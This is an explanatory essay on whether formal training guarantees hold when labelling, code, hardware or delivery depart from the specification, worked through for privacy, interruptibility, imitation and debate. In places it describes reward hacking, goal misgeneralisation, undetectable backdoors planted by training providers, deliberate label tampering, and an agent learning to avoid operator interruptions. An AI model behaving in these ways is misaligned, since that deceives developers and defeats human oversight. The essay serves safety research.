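# Do formal guarantees about training hold for the trained model when the training is carried out imperfectly?

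## What a guarantee about training is, and who carries the training out

A training guarantee is a theorem that a machine-learning model trained by a given procedure will have a stated property, always or with a stated probability. Some guarantees, for example, limit how much a model can reveal about any one person's data. The theorem covers runs that follow the procedure exactly, but a deployed model comes from an actual run, in which contractors labelled data, engineers wrote the code that scored the model and rented machines did the arithmetic. The contractors or engineers may have departed from the procedure, on purpose or without noticing. Whether the theorem still has any bearing on the model then depends on what they did differently and how much deviation the proof allows.

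Few guarantees exist for large neural networks. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, described a "dire lack" of them for the popular architectures and training methods. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, judged that existing work could not deliver provable guarantees for such systems and proposed aiming for statistical ones. A training guarantee therefore probably applies to a simplified procedure or to one stage of a longer one, and anyone relying on it needs to know which.

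### The vocabulary of training

A neural network consists of many simple processing units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly one unit acts on the next. For a given network design, the weights determine how the model responds to an input. Training is the search for good weights, and it proceeds by small corrections called gradient updates. The training program runs the model on a batch of examples and computes a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs were. It then computes the gradient, which gives for each weight the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew. The update moves every weight a little in the opposite direction:

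$$\theta_{i+1} = \theta_i - \eta\, g_i$$

Here $\theta_i$ stands for the weights before step $i$, $g_i$ for the gradient and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. A weight of 0.50 with a gradient of 2 and a learning rate of 0.01 becomes 0.48. Most practical versions also keep running averages of earlier gradients, called the optimizer state.

A label is the answer that a person attaches to an example, such as "spam" on an email. Open-ended writing often has no single right answer, so developers collect preference comparisons, in which a labeller reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how developers use these comparisons to train the model. They first train a reward model, a second network that predicts which response people will prefer. In the usual formula, the predicted probability that response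 $y^+$ beats response $y^-$ is $\sigma(r(y^+) - r(y^-))$, where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma$ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. If $y^+$ scores one point higher than $y^-$, the probability is about 73%. Developers then train the main model to produce responses that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

That last stage is reinforcement learning. A reward is a score for behaviour, and an episode is one attempt at a task, from start to finish. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) uses a very simple case, in which a program places an agent in a small maze with a coloured object. Reaching the object earns 1 point, every other move subtracts 0.1, and the episode ends at the object or after 200 moves. An agent that reaches the object on its tenth move therefore scores 0.1 in total.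 For a language model, an episode might be an attempt to fix a piece of software, and the reward code, the program that scores the attempt, might run a set of tests or use a reward model. The training program then uses the scored attempts to update the weights so that successful strategies become more likely.

### From theorem to weights

Four links connect a theorem to a finished model: theorem to specification, specification to code, code to training run, and training run to delivered weights. The specification is the written description of the training procedure, including its data, labels, rewards, update rule, settings and order of steps.

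A theorem about training rests on assumptions, such as that examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and the training specification may not satisfy them. If the proof needs independent comparisons but the specification sends each labeller twenty near-identical prompts in a row, the guarantee does not apply even when everyone follows the specification exactly. The proof may also concern the wrong property. Leike and colleagues considered proving that a model meets a specification that a separately trained model supplies, and pointed out that such a proof is only as useful as the learned specification is accurate.

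Written methods tend to omit details that whoever writes the code has to fill in. *IdeaAMBIG* (2026), a benchmark of such omissions, has categories for procedures that a paper names without describing and for missing details of a model's structure. These omissions can have a large effect. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) reports an independent attempt to reproduce a system called LeWorldModel. The original paper's appendix specified ten passes through the training data, but the released configuration file specified one hundred. The reproducers' own version, built from the released files, stopped improving almost at once. After they corrected four conventions that no released configuration file recorded, the loss on held-out data fell to a thirty-sixth of its former value within the same ten passes. They did not rerun the original training script, so the result is evidence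 that the configuration files are an inadequate specification, but not that the original training run was flawed.

Proofs about a specification do not show that the code matches it. *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026), a one-person case study in banking software, reports that the proofs hold for the specification, but an AI assistant wrote the code and nobody proved that it matches. Checks during execution raised confidence, but only for the paths that the program took. Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed mismatches between specification and code in training, in which they accidentally graded models' reasoning text.

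Correct code can still produce a faulty run. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) proposes correctness conditions for the individual operations that chips perform during training, but acknowledges that a run can fail even when every condition is met. The order of examples may depend on which of two processes loads its data first. The optimizer state may become corrupt. Rounding differences may accumulate over ten billion steps, which no short test would reveal. Two chips of the same model can also behave slightly differently.

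The last link can fail even though the weights are simply the file that the run saves to disk. Somebody has to copy and deliver that file, and the delivered file may come from a different run, or from the right run followed by extra training.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, a proposal for certifying training runs, write the later links down compactly. Step $i$ takes the weights $\theta_i$, the optimizer state $s_i$ and a batch of data $d_i$, and returns new weights and a new state. The trainer declares an update function $f$, and the machines execute some function that may or may not be $f$. A step is invalid when

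$$(\theta_{i+1}, s_{i+1}) \neq f(\theta_i, s_i, d_i)$$

and a run that executes the declared updates throughout has no invalid steps. Liu and Sharma treat separately the case in which every recorded step is valid and the delivered weights appear nowhere in the record. For anyone who relies on contractors the definition has a limit, because labels enter as part of $d_i$. A step that correctly processes a wrong label is a valid step. A faithful run in the full sense, one that carried out the specification exactly, needs correct labels and rewards as well as correct arithmetic.

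### Two gaps

An execution gap exists when a training run departs from its specification. A coverage gap exists when the theorem covers less than people suppose, even if the run follows its specification exactly. Audits of labels, code and machines can narrow the execution gap but not the coverage gap.

The best-known example of a coverage gap is goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns to competently pursue a goal that matched the intended one only during training. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) described the problem in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, before that name for it was current, using an imaginary maze. The reward is 1 for reaching a door, and every door in training is red. An agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things earn identical rewards, so nothing in the training data favours one over the other.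 In a maze with a blue door and some red furniture, the first agent would head for the door and the second for the furniture. Hubinger and colleagues were mainly concerned with models that themselves search for actions that serve some internal objective, and warned that "safety properties of the base optimizer may not transfer to the mesa-optimizer", meaning from the training algorithm to the model it produces. The maze example does not depend on the model carrying out such a search, since an agent with a plain reflex towards red would fail in the same way.

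The example was hypothetical in 2019, but experiments have since produced the effect. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) concerns a language model trained on correctly labelled multiple-choice questions whose answer was option A. The model learned to choose the position, and its written reasoning could support the correct answer while it picked the rewarded letter. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a case closer to everyday use, in which an agent learns from perfectly labelled examples to predict whether code is correct. The agent may have learned to predict either correctness or what a human engineer would conclude, and these differ on code written to fool the engineer.

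Bensalem and colleagues define error in a way that shows what a theorem about the training distribution leaves out. They add up the inputs on which the model is wrong, each weighted by the probability of meeting it in use:

$$G = \sum_x \mathbf{1}[N(x) \neq f(x)]\; O_p(x)$$

In this formula, $N(x)$ is the model's answer, $f(x)$ is the true answer (not the update function above), and $O_p(x)$ is the probability that input $x$ comes up in use. A guarantee about training data uses different weights in place of $O_p$. If blue doors never occur in training but make up 5% of doors in use, an agent that fails on all of them has an error of zero under the training weights and 5% under $O_p$.

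A theorem may also concern an optimum that training never reaches. Leike and colleagues observed that an agent with a correct reward can still behave badly because it explored too little or training stalled, and that this happens even to agents proven optimal in a certain technical sense.

The two gaps can interact. Brown and Young trained 108 agents, most of them in two stages to seek one object and then another, in mazes that each held a single object. They then tested the agents on 276 pairs of objects in mazes that held two. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second. When the two target objects shared a colour or shape, reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably. The agents were small networks in toy mazes, and large language models may behave differently. But if the finding carries over, an engineer who runs two stages in the wrong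 order could get a model that scores as expected on the training tasks but behaves differently from the specified model elsewhere.

### Who carries out a run

Much of the labelling is now large-scale contract work. Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than 4 million US dollars every day, or roughly 130 dollars each, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). In bianet's *Humans in the machine*, one such worker says that the client on her project sharply cut the time allowed per task, that workers were not paid for tasks that ran over the limit, and that the workforce tripled. This is a single account and gives no error rate, but such conditions might lead to labelling errors.

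A second group of suppliers builds the tasks and graders for reinforcement learning. Barber and Denain gathered views from 18 people in the trade for a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI. They found that the builders include specialised start-ups, in-house teams and established data companies such as Mercor, Surge and Turing, which used to sell mainly human-labelled data. The same supplier can therefore provide both the labels and the reward code for a run. Quality control was a common worry, and one researcher wondered how to make sure that contractors were not using language models to do the work. The builders often do not know whether a customer will use their tasks for reinforcement learning or to collect worked examples, so it is hard for them to know what a proof about the run would require of their product.

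The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that some developers train on their own machines and others rent from specialised compute providers. It also describes decentralised training, in which processors or data centres in different places train one model together. If such a project accepts volunteers' machines, part of the arithmetic runs on hardware whose owners may have no contract with the developer.

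The delegated run is an invented example of this arrangement. A developer has a specification and a guarantee that holds for faithful runs. A contractor labels 100,000 preference comparisons, and the developer trains a reward model on them. The main model then goes through 200,000 reinforcement-learning episodes on rented machines, in 10,000 updates of 20 episodes each. One wrong comparison is 0.001% of the labels, but it influences the reward model that scores all 200,000 episodes. One wrong update is 0.01% of the updates, but every later update starts from the weights it produced.

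### Accident and intent

A deviation is any difference between the actual run and the specification, whether accidental or deliberate. Suppose the contractor in the delegated run is careless and gets 1,000 comparisons wrong at random. If the developer rechecks 300 randomly chosen comparisons, the chance of finding at least one error is $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95%. Now suppose the contractor is careful, but one employee deliberately reverses 50 comparisons that all mention a certain product. The same recheck has about a 14% chance of finding at least one of these, and a single reversed comparison would look like an ordinary mistake. The tampered set also has a higher share of correct labels than the careless one. Whether 50 reversals would affect the trained model is an empirical question.

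Conversely, checks against tampering can miss careless errors. A commitment, a short cryptographic fingerprint of the data, lets the developer confirm that nobody altered the labels after delivery, but it still matches if all 1,000 errors were there from the start.

Deliberate deviation is hard to find partly because the person responsible can choose where to put it. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) explains that customers can easily verify simple properties of a delivered model but can hardly confirm how it behaves on every input they care about. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a training provider, such as one a bank hires to build its loan model, could return a classifier with a hidden means of changing its decisions that the customer would never detect. How often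 anyone does this is unknown. Even a plausible training record may not rule out deviation. Some methods look for traces that the declared data leaves in a model during training, but Liu and Sharma object that a model also trained on undeclared data can contain all of those traces.

Accidental and deliberate errors are sometimes hard to separate. A labeller who pastes every prompt into a chatbot knowingly breaks the rules but isn't trying to manipulate the model. The resulting errors will probably follow the chatbot's habits, so they shouldn't be treated as random noise. A calculation of how much error a guarantee can tolerate can average over where random errors fall. If someone chooses where the errors go, the calculation has to assume the worst placement, and the amount of error it allows is usually much smaller.

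## Writing down what the guarantee assumes about the run

A published theorem rarely states every assumption its proof uses. Anyone who wants to rely on it can go through the proof and write down what each step assumes. Some of these assumptions concern the world or the model's design. Others depend on how the training was carried out, and for each of those the developer can ask which record would show that it held. The guaranteed property needs the same scrutiny, since a formal definition of safety can be too narrow to exclude catastrophe, as Dung and Mai note in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2026).

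### Differentially private training

A model can memorise a training example and reveal it later. Differential privacy limits this risk by making the trained model almost as likely to come out the same if any one record had been missing. A randomised training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and for every set $S$ of possible outputs,

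$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

The number $\varepsilon$ limits how much one record can change the odds, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for outcomes that break that limit. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, an outcome that has a 10% chance without someone's record has at most about an 11% chance with it. Since $S$ can be any set, the guarantee covers every possible model and anything someone later computes from the weights.

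Noisy gradient descent meets this definition with two changes to ordinary training. The program computes a separate gradient for each record and clips it, shrinking any gradient longer than a fixed length $C$ to length $C$. It then adds up the clipped gradients and adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to each coordinate of the sum. After clipping, one record can change the sum by at most $C$, and the noise hides a change of that size.

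The strength of the protection can be calculated from the privacy loss, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the same noisy sum with and without the record. In the worst case, the noise gives this loss a normal distribution with mean $1/(2\sigma^2)$ and standard deviation $1/\sigma$. For $\sigma = 5$ these are 0.02 and 0.2, so the loss exceeds 1 only when it is more than 4.9 standard deviations above its mean, which happens about 5 times in 10 million. One update therefore satisfies the definition with $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 5 \times 10^{-7}$.

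Privacy losses add up over thousands of updates, but random sampling keeps the total manageable. If each record enters each batch independently with probability $q$, the $\varepsilon$ of one update falls to $\ln(1 + q(e^{\varepsilon} - 1))$. If the developer in the delegated run trains the reward model this way, and each of the 100,000 comparisons has a 0.1% chance of entering each batch, the $\varepsilon$ of each update falls from 1 to about 0.0017.

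The privacy guarantee doesn't depend on the labels being correct. The proof compares any two datasets, including bad ones, so the contractor could mislabel every comparison without weakening the guarantee. But the guarantee depends heavily on the code being correct. If the code fails to clip one record's gradient, and that gradient is 20 times longer than $C$, the privacy loss in that update has a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 4, and it exceeds 1 about 96% of the time. The noise must also be unpredictable, because anyone who knows the random seed can subtract it. Noise that is unpredictable but too small does less harm. With $\sigma = 4.5$ instead of 5, $\delta$ rises about twelvefold at the same $\varepsilon$.

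Developers can easily get the sampling wrong without noticing. Many training programs shuffle the records and work through them in order, so the formula for independent sampling does not apply and the developer needs a different proof, often with a weaker bound. The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. If each comparison counts as one record and one labeller produced 20 of them, the guarantee for that person has an $\varepsilon$ 20 times as large and a larger $\delta$. Computers also draw noise from a finite grid of numbers, so even correct code only approximates the exact noise in the proof, and audits of private-training code have to consider whether the grid leaks information.

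### Safe interruptibility

An operator who sees a robot heading for trouble may press a button that makes it do something else. A robot that learns from reward might then learn to avoid the places where people press the button. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, looked for learning algorithms without this tendency. In their model, an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's choice of action with the operator's, and the probability that a requested interruption takes effect rises towards 1 over time. Roughly, they call a learner safely interruptible if its own policy $\pi$ nevertheless becomes as good as the best policy for a world without interruptions:

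$$\lim_{t \to \infty}\left[V^{*}(h_t) - V^{\pi}(h_t)\right] = 0$$

Here $h_t$ is the history so far, including interruptions. $V^{\pi}(h_t)$ is the agent's expected reward if it followed $\pi$ without interruption from then on, and $V^{*}(h_t)$ is the highest expected reward under any policy.

Q-learning, a standard algorithm, qualifies without modification. It keeps a table with an estimated value $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in each situation $s$. After taking an action, receiving reward $r$ and arriving in situation $s'$, it updates the table with learning rate $\eta$:

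$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(s,a) + \eta\left[r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b)\right]$$

The factor $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The maximum runs over all actions available in $s'$, so its value doesn't depend on which action the agent takes next or whether an operator chose it. Sarsa, a closely related algorithm, replaces the maximum with the value of the action taken next, so the operator's choices affect its estimates.

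Suppose a robot can earn 10 by going through a gate or 5 by taking a side route. At the gate, the operator turns it back 80% of the time, in which case it earns nothing. Without discounting, Q-learning values reaching the gate at 10 and keeps heading there. Sarsa values it at $0.2 \times 10 = 2$ and learns to take the side route, so in effect it learns to avoid the operator. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by having Sarsa use the action that its uninterrupted policy would have chosen.

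The proof also requires the agent to try every action in every situation infinitely often, and interruptions make this harder. Suppose that on the $n$th visit to a situation the agent explores with probability $1/\sqrt{n}$ and escapes interruption with probability $1/\sqrt{n}$. It does both with probability $1/n$, and since $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$ grows without limit, it explores without interruption infinitely often. If both probabilities fall as $1/n$ instead, the expected number of uninterrupted explorations is only about 1.6 in total, and the agent may never learn the value of the best action. The same problem arises if the operator's interruptions become perfectly reliable too early.

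The guarantee also depends on how the run is logged, which is easy to overlook because logging isn't part of the algorithm. When the operator turns the robot back, the log has to record the action "turn back". If it records the robot's intended action, "go through", Q-learning averages the zero reward into the value of going through and acquires the same bias as Sarsa. In the gate example, the robot still prefers the gate if the log gets fewer than 25% of the interruptions wrong, but switches to the side route above that threshold. Reward shaping, which adds extra rewards to speed up learning, can also introduce the bias if a bonus depends on whether an interruption occurred. Even with a perfect log, the proof for Q-learning covers only tables with finitely many entries, and neural networks that estimate the same values have no general guarantee of convergence.

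### Imitation with a demonstrator on call

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) proved a guarantee for a program that learns to act like a human demonstrator and can ask her to choose an action at any moment. Earlier theory assumed that the environment restarts, which undoes the effects of earlier mistakes. Cohen and colleagues dropped that assumption, so their guarantee has to cover the program's mistakes from the start.

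The imitator starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator. Each has a prior weight, and the weights shift towards models that predict her recorded actions well. At every step the imitator ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and all the models above it. For each action, it uses the lowest probability that any kept model assigns. Suppose there are two possible actions and the imitator keeps two models. One gives the actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the other gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator takes the first action with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.3. With the remaining probability of 0.1, it asks the demonstrator to act.

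This works because, as long as the true model is among those kept, the lowest probability cannot exceed the demonstrator's own. Counting the cases in which she acts herself, the total probability of any action is at most $1 + u$ times what it would be under her alone, where $u$ is the probability of a query. The imitator must therefore keep the true model and ask less often over time. With $w$ for the prior weight of the true model and $|A|$ for the number of actions, Cohen and colleagues prove that

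$$\Pr[\text{true model always kept}] \ge 1 - \frac{\alpha}{w}$$

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t u_t^3\Big] \le \frac{|A|}{\alpha^{3}}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right)$$

From these they derive their main theorem: if the true model stays on the kept list, then as an event's probability under the demonstrator approaches zero, so does an upper bound on its probability under the imitator.

The theorem's limit on an event's probability falls very slowly as the demonstrator becomes less likely to cause the event. With two actions, $w = 0.1$, $\alpha = 0.01$ and 10,000 decisions, the limit drops below 100% only if the demonstrator would cause the event with a probability under about $10^{-160{,}000}$. The cruder argument that each decision at most doubles the probability does better, but it still requires a probability under about $10^{-3{,}010}$. There is also a chance of up to $\alpha/w$, or 10%, that the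 imitator drops the true model at some point. A smaller $\alpha$ reduces this chance but loosens the limit on queries. Cohen and colleagues describe the dependence on $w$ as disappointing and do not know whether a better bound exists.

Their simulation went much better than the bounds require. An imitator with about half a million candidate models recommended restaurants to three clients, who would quit once the recommendations clearly failed to match their tastes. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it consulted the demonstrator an average of about 487 times per run, and no client quit. If all the models start with equal weight, the theorem's limit on the sum of cubed query probabilities is about $2 \times 10^{50}$ for this setup, although the sum would only reach 32,768 even if the imitator consulted the demonstrator at every step.

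Two of the premises are hard to check. The list must contain the demonstrator's exact policy, which Cohen and colleagues admit is often unrealistic, and $\alpha$ must be smaller than the prior weight of that unknown policy. The premises about execution are more concrete. The answers to queries must come from the demonstrator, not from a colleague or a chatbot. The environment must respond to an action the same way whoever chose it. The program must also wait for an answer, because if it acts on its best guess whenever the demonstrator is slow to reply, it acts alone in exactly the cases where the models disagree.

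A single recording error can invalidate the guarantee. In the restaurant example, some models assign probability 1 to a client wanting a Michelin star. If the log contains one recommendation without a star, even because of a typing error, the weight of those models drops to zero permanently, and the imitator loses the true model if it is one of them. An error has a much smaller effect when it concerns a feature that the demonstrator might choose either a third or two thirds of the time, because it changes the relative weights of those two possibilities by only a factor of two.

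Researchers debated at length on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety researchers, whether the guarantee still holds when training is only approximate. Cohen had announced the result there in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021). Inner alignment is the problem of getting a trained model to pursue the objective its developers trained it on. Evan Hubinger, lead author of the paper with the red-door maze, objected that Cohen had assumed the problem away by treating the model as a perfect Bayesian reasoner, one that weighs every hypothesis exactly as probability theory prescribes. Rohin Shah replied that the Bayesian reasoning represents the training process, which selects among candidate models. Some candidates might behave well until a critical moment, and the algorithm limits the chance that one of these takes control. Hubinger withdrew his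 original comment but maintained that most of the danger comes from the ways gradient descent differs from perfect Bayesian reasoning.

Much of the disagreement is about how many models training produces. The theorem requires a set of plausible models that includes the true one, so that disagreement between them can trigger a query. Gradient descent usually produces a single network. Vanessa Kosoy suggested training several networks and checking how well they agree, while accepting that this would have no formal guarantee. Hubinger expected networks from the same training process to make highly correlated errors. When another commenter raised a similar worry about *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen agreed and said he claimed a solution only for idealised Bayesian reasoning. By his account, then, the guarantee does not extend to networks trained in the usual way. A group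 of networks might still provide some protection, but we would need experiments to find out how much.

Paul Christiano raised a different objection, which applies even to the ideal version. Imagine $N$ candidate models, only one of them correct, and $N$ decisions that could each end in catastrophe. On one of these decisions, all the wrong models recommend the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, all but one of the wrong models recommend the right action, and the remaining one predicts that it would be catastrophic. So on every decision, one model disagrees with all the rest, and the imitator has to ask every time because it cannot tell when that model is the correct one. The number of queries then grows in proportion to $1/w$, which could be astronomically large. Cohen conceded that his bound is even worse than that, but he found the scenario far-fetched because most wrong models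 would probably make a mistake early and lose their weight. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) have since disputed six arguments that advanced imitators could cause human extinction, including Hubinger's argument about deceptive models.

### Debate

In debate, two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a human judge, whose verdict provides the reward. The judge does not need to understand the whole problem, because the debaters narrow their dispute to a single small claim. A known weakness is the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose someone multiplies two huge secret primes. A quick test shows that the resulting number is not prime, but nobody can find its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater can claim that the number is prime, divide the possible factors into ten ranges and assert that each range contains none. The opponent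 knows that one of the ten claims is false but cannot tell which.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras avoided this in an earlier protocol, doubly-efficient debate. An efficient honest debater can always win under that protocol, but the debaters have to write out the entire argument in a form that humans could judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) removes that requirement by giving the debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, answers the question and breaks her argument into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true. Alice picks one that she thinks Bob has misjudged, states whether his estimate is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down further. After several rounds they reach a claim small enough for the human to judge. Alice earns a reward when Bob's estimates are inconsistent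 in the direction she predicted. In the example of the secret primes, Bob can give each of the ten claims a 10% chance of being false. Alice can't locate the false one either, so she has little to gain.

Good arguments must be stable to withstand Bob's doubts. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability $x$ of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most $\rho x$. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. The majority still favors the drug unless at least a sixth of all studies are flawed, so the conclusion is stable with $\rho = 4$. A long chain of reasoning that depends on every step could be much less stable.

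For a debate of depth $d$, an honest Alice with a stable argument, who can answer every subclaim correctly, expects a payoff of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ against any Bob. If another Alice answers only a fraction $p$ of the questions correctly, there is a Bob who limits her average payoff to

$$\frac{p}{\rho^{d+1}} + \lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is an error term that shrinks as Bob gets more computation. An Alice who earns close to the maximum must therefore be right nearly all the time. The resulting theorem concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob responds to it. If each player comes within $\varepsilon/\rho^{d+1}$ of the best payoff available, Alice answers more than $1 - 5\varepsilon$ of the questions correctly. This $\varepsilon$ is an error rate and has nothing to do with the privacy parameter.

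Training therefore has to come very near the equilibrium. With $\rho = 4$, $d = 3$ and a target of 95% correct answers, $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and both players must be within $0.01/256$, or about 0.00004, of their best payoff. Alice must also have a stable, answerable argument for all but about 1 question in 25,600. Two more levels of argument reduce the permitted gap to 0.0000024. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists. The procedure it uses to construct him needs the correct answers in advance, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that nobody could run it, so finding a good enough Bob is left to ordinary training. Bob's size also grows with $1/\lambda^2$, which at this precision is about 655 million before other factors.

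Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose using Alice's average payoff to judge whether training succeeded. If single payoffs have a standard deviation of 0.5, the 200,000 episodes of the delegated run would determine the average to within about 0.001. This is enough to distinguish the honest payoff of 0.004 from zero, but confirming the gap of 0.00004 would take more than 100 million debates. The check also depends on Bob playing well, because a dishonest Alice can earn a high payoff against a weak Bob.

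The theorem treats the judge as an oracle and defines a correct answer as one that the oracle's judgements support. If people are systematically wrong about something, a faithful run will train Alice to agree with them, which is a coverage gap. If a tired contractor gives a verdict that careful people would reject, that is an execution error, and the theorem has no term for it. Such a term can be added, because a wrong verdict changes the payoff of a debate by at most 1. If at most a fraction $e$ of debates have wrong verdicts, whatever strategies the debaters use, the guarantee holds as long as the distance from equilibrium plus $2e$ stays below $\varepsilon/\rho^{d+1}$. Even with perfect training, the 95% target then allows fewer than four wrong verdicts in 200,000 debates. Meeting this limit for every strategy is difficult, because debaters who benefit from a judge's mistakes will steer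 towards the questions that produce them. A safety case built on debate would need separate evidence that the limit is met.

Smaller details of the protocol are premises too. A trusted source must supply the random draws, and in the final round the program must question Alice without showing her the rest of the debate. The list of premises must also come from a correct version of the theorem. An earlier preprint had an error in its main result because it defined stability with conditional probabilities (how likely each subclaim is given the others), so a developer who worked from it would have tested arguments for the wrong property. The corrected version uses the probability of each subclaim on its own.

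### Three ways a premise can fail

When a premise is slightly false, the theorem may still apply with a looser bound. The guarantee may instead be useful only up to a certain amount of deviation. Or it may fail immediately, because the proof does not cover any deviation of that kind, however small.

These categories describe the effect on the theorem, and the trained model may be less affected. Suppose the chance of free exploration in the interruption example falls as $1/n^{1.01}$ instead of $1/n$. The infinite sum is then finite, so the premise is false and the proof fails. Yet after a million visits the expected number of free explorations is 13.5 instead of 14.4, a difference that a practical test would probably miss. An unclipped gradient also invalidates the proof that assumes clipping, but it can do immediate harm.

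| If the premise is slightly false | Guarantee | Premise | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bound loosens | Privacy | The noise is as large as specified | $\sigma = 4.5$ instead of 5 raises $\delta$ about twelvefold |
| The bound loosens | Privacy | Each person contributes one record | 20 records from one person multiply $\varepsilon$ by 20 |
| It fails past a threshold | Interruptibility | The log records the action actually taken | The robot avoids the gate once the log gets over 25% of interruptions wrong |
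| It fails past a threshold | Imitation | $\alpha$ is well below the true model's prior weight | No assurance of keeping the true model once $\alpha$ reaches $w$ |
| It fails past a threshold | Debate | Both players are near their best payoff | With $\rho = 4$ and $d = 3$, no assurance at a gap of 0.0008 |
| It fails past a threshold | Debate | Verdicts match careful human judgement | In the same debate, no assurance at 1 wrong verdict in 2,560 |
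| It fails at once | Privacy | The program clips every record's gradient | One unclipped gradient can be arbitrarily long |
| It fails at once | Privacy | Nobody can predict the noise | Anyone with the random seed can subtract it |
| It fails at once | Interruptibility | The agent tries every action infinitely often | Free exploration that falls as $1/n^{1.01}$ |
| It fails at once | Imitation | The list contains the demonstrator's exact policy | Cohen and colleagues leave near matches to future work |
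| It fails at once | Imitation | The log never contradicts a certainty of the true model | One mistyped answer removes the true model permanently |

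## Calculating how much error the guarantee can absorb

A developer who suspects a deviation has to calculate how much of the guarantee still holds. Standard calculations exist for runs that probably contain no deviation, errors that have already changed the weights, and training data with some wrong records. Each gives an upper limit on the damage, but the limit is sometimes too high to be useful.

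### Rare deviations

Imagine two runs that use the same random numbers. One follows the specification. The other is the actual run, which departs from the specification with probability $p$. If no deviation occurs, both runs produce the same model. The actual model can therefore be bad only if the ideal model is bad too or a deviation occurred, so

$$\Pr[\text{actual model is bad}] \le \Pr[\text{ideal model is bad}] + p$$

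If a theorem limits the chance of a bad model to 1% and there is a 2% chance of a deviation, the limit rises to 3%. This holds whether the deviation is accidental or deliberate. Similarly, the expected value of a score between 0 and 1 changes by at most $p$, the chance of a deviation.

If each of the 10,000 updates in the delegated run goes wrong with probability $r$, then $p$ is at most $10{,}000\,r$, even if the errors are correlated. To keep $p$ below 1%, $r$ has to be below one in a million. For the 100,000 comparisons, the same target requires an error rate below one in 10 million. A contractor who gets 1% of them wrong at random has about a 1 in $10^{436}$ chance of getting them all right, so $p$ is practically 1 and the bound is useless for labels.

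A guarantee with a very small failure probability also needs a very small probability that training deviates from its specification. Suppose a private training program deviates with probability $p$, whichever dataset it runs on. If we apply the bound to both datasets in the definition of differential privacy, $\varepsilon$ stays the same and $\delta$ rises by $(1 + e^{\varepsilon})p$. For the single update in the previous section, with $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 5 \times 10^{-7}$, even a one-in-a-million chance of a deviation makes $\delta$ about eight times as large. A 1% chance that the clipping code has a bug raises $\delta$ to almost 4%.

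The number $p$ describes the risk before anyone examines the run. Once an engineer finds a deviation, the bound gives no information about that model, because it would hold even if every deviation produced a bad model. If there was a 2% chance of tampering and an audit would have caught 95% of cases, a clean audit lowers $p$ to about 0.1%. But the initial 2% is a judgement about people's intentions, and a contractor's record of honest mistakes is a poor guide to it.

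### How far an early error can spread

Suppose an early error shifts the weights by a distance $d$ and the run then continues correctly. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015) worked out in *Train faster, generalize better* how such a gap can change over the steps that follow. They wanted to bound the influence of a single training example, but their argument applies to any early difference.

Compare the run with an error-free run that processes the same batches. Let $L$ be a limit on how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move, so that at two points a distance $d$ apart, the gradients differ by at most $Ld$. An update moves the weights by the learning rate $\eta$ times the gradient, so one update can widen the gap by at most $\eta L d$. After $T$ updates,

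$$d_T \le (1 + \eta L)^T\, d$$

With $\eta L = 0.001$ and the 10,000 updates of the delegated run, the factor is about 22,000. An error made with only 1,000 updates left can grow by a factor of at most 2.7.

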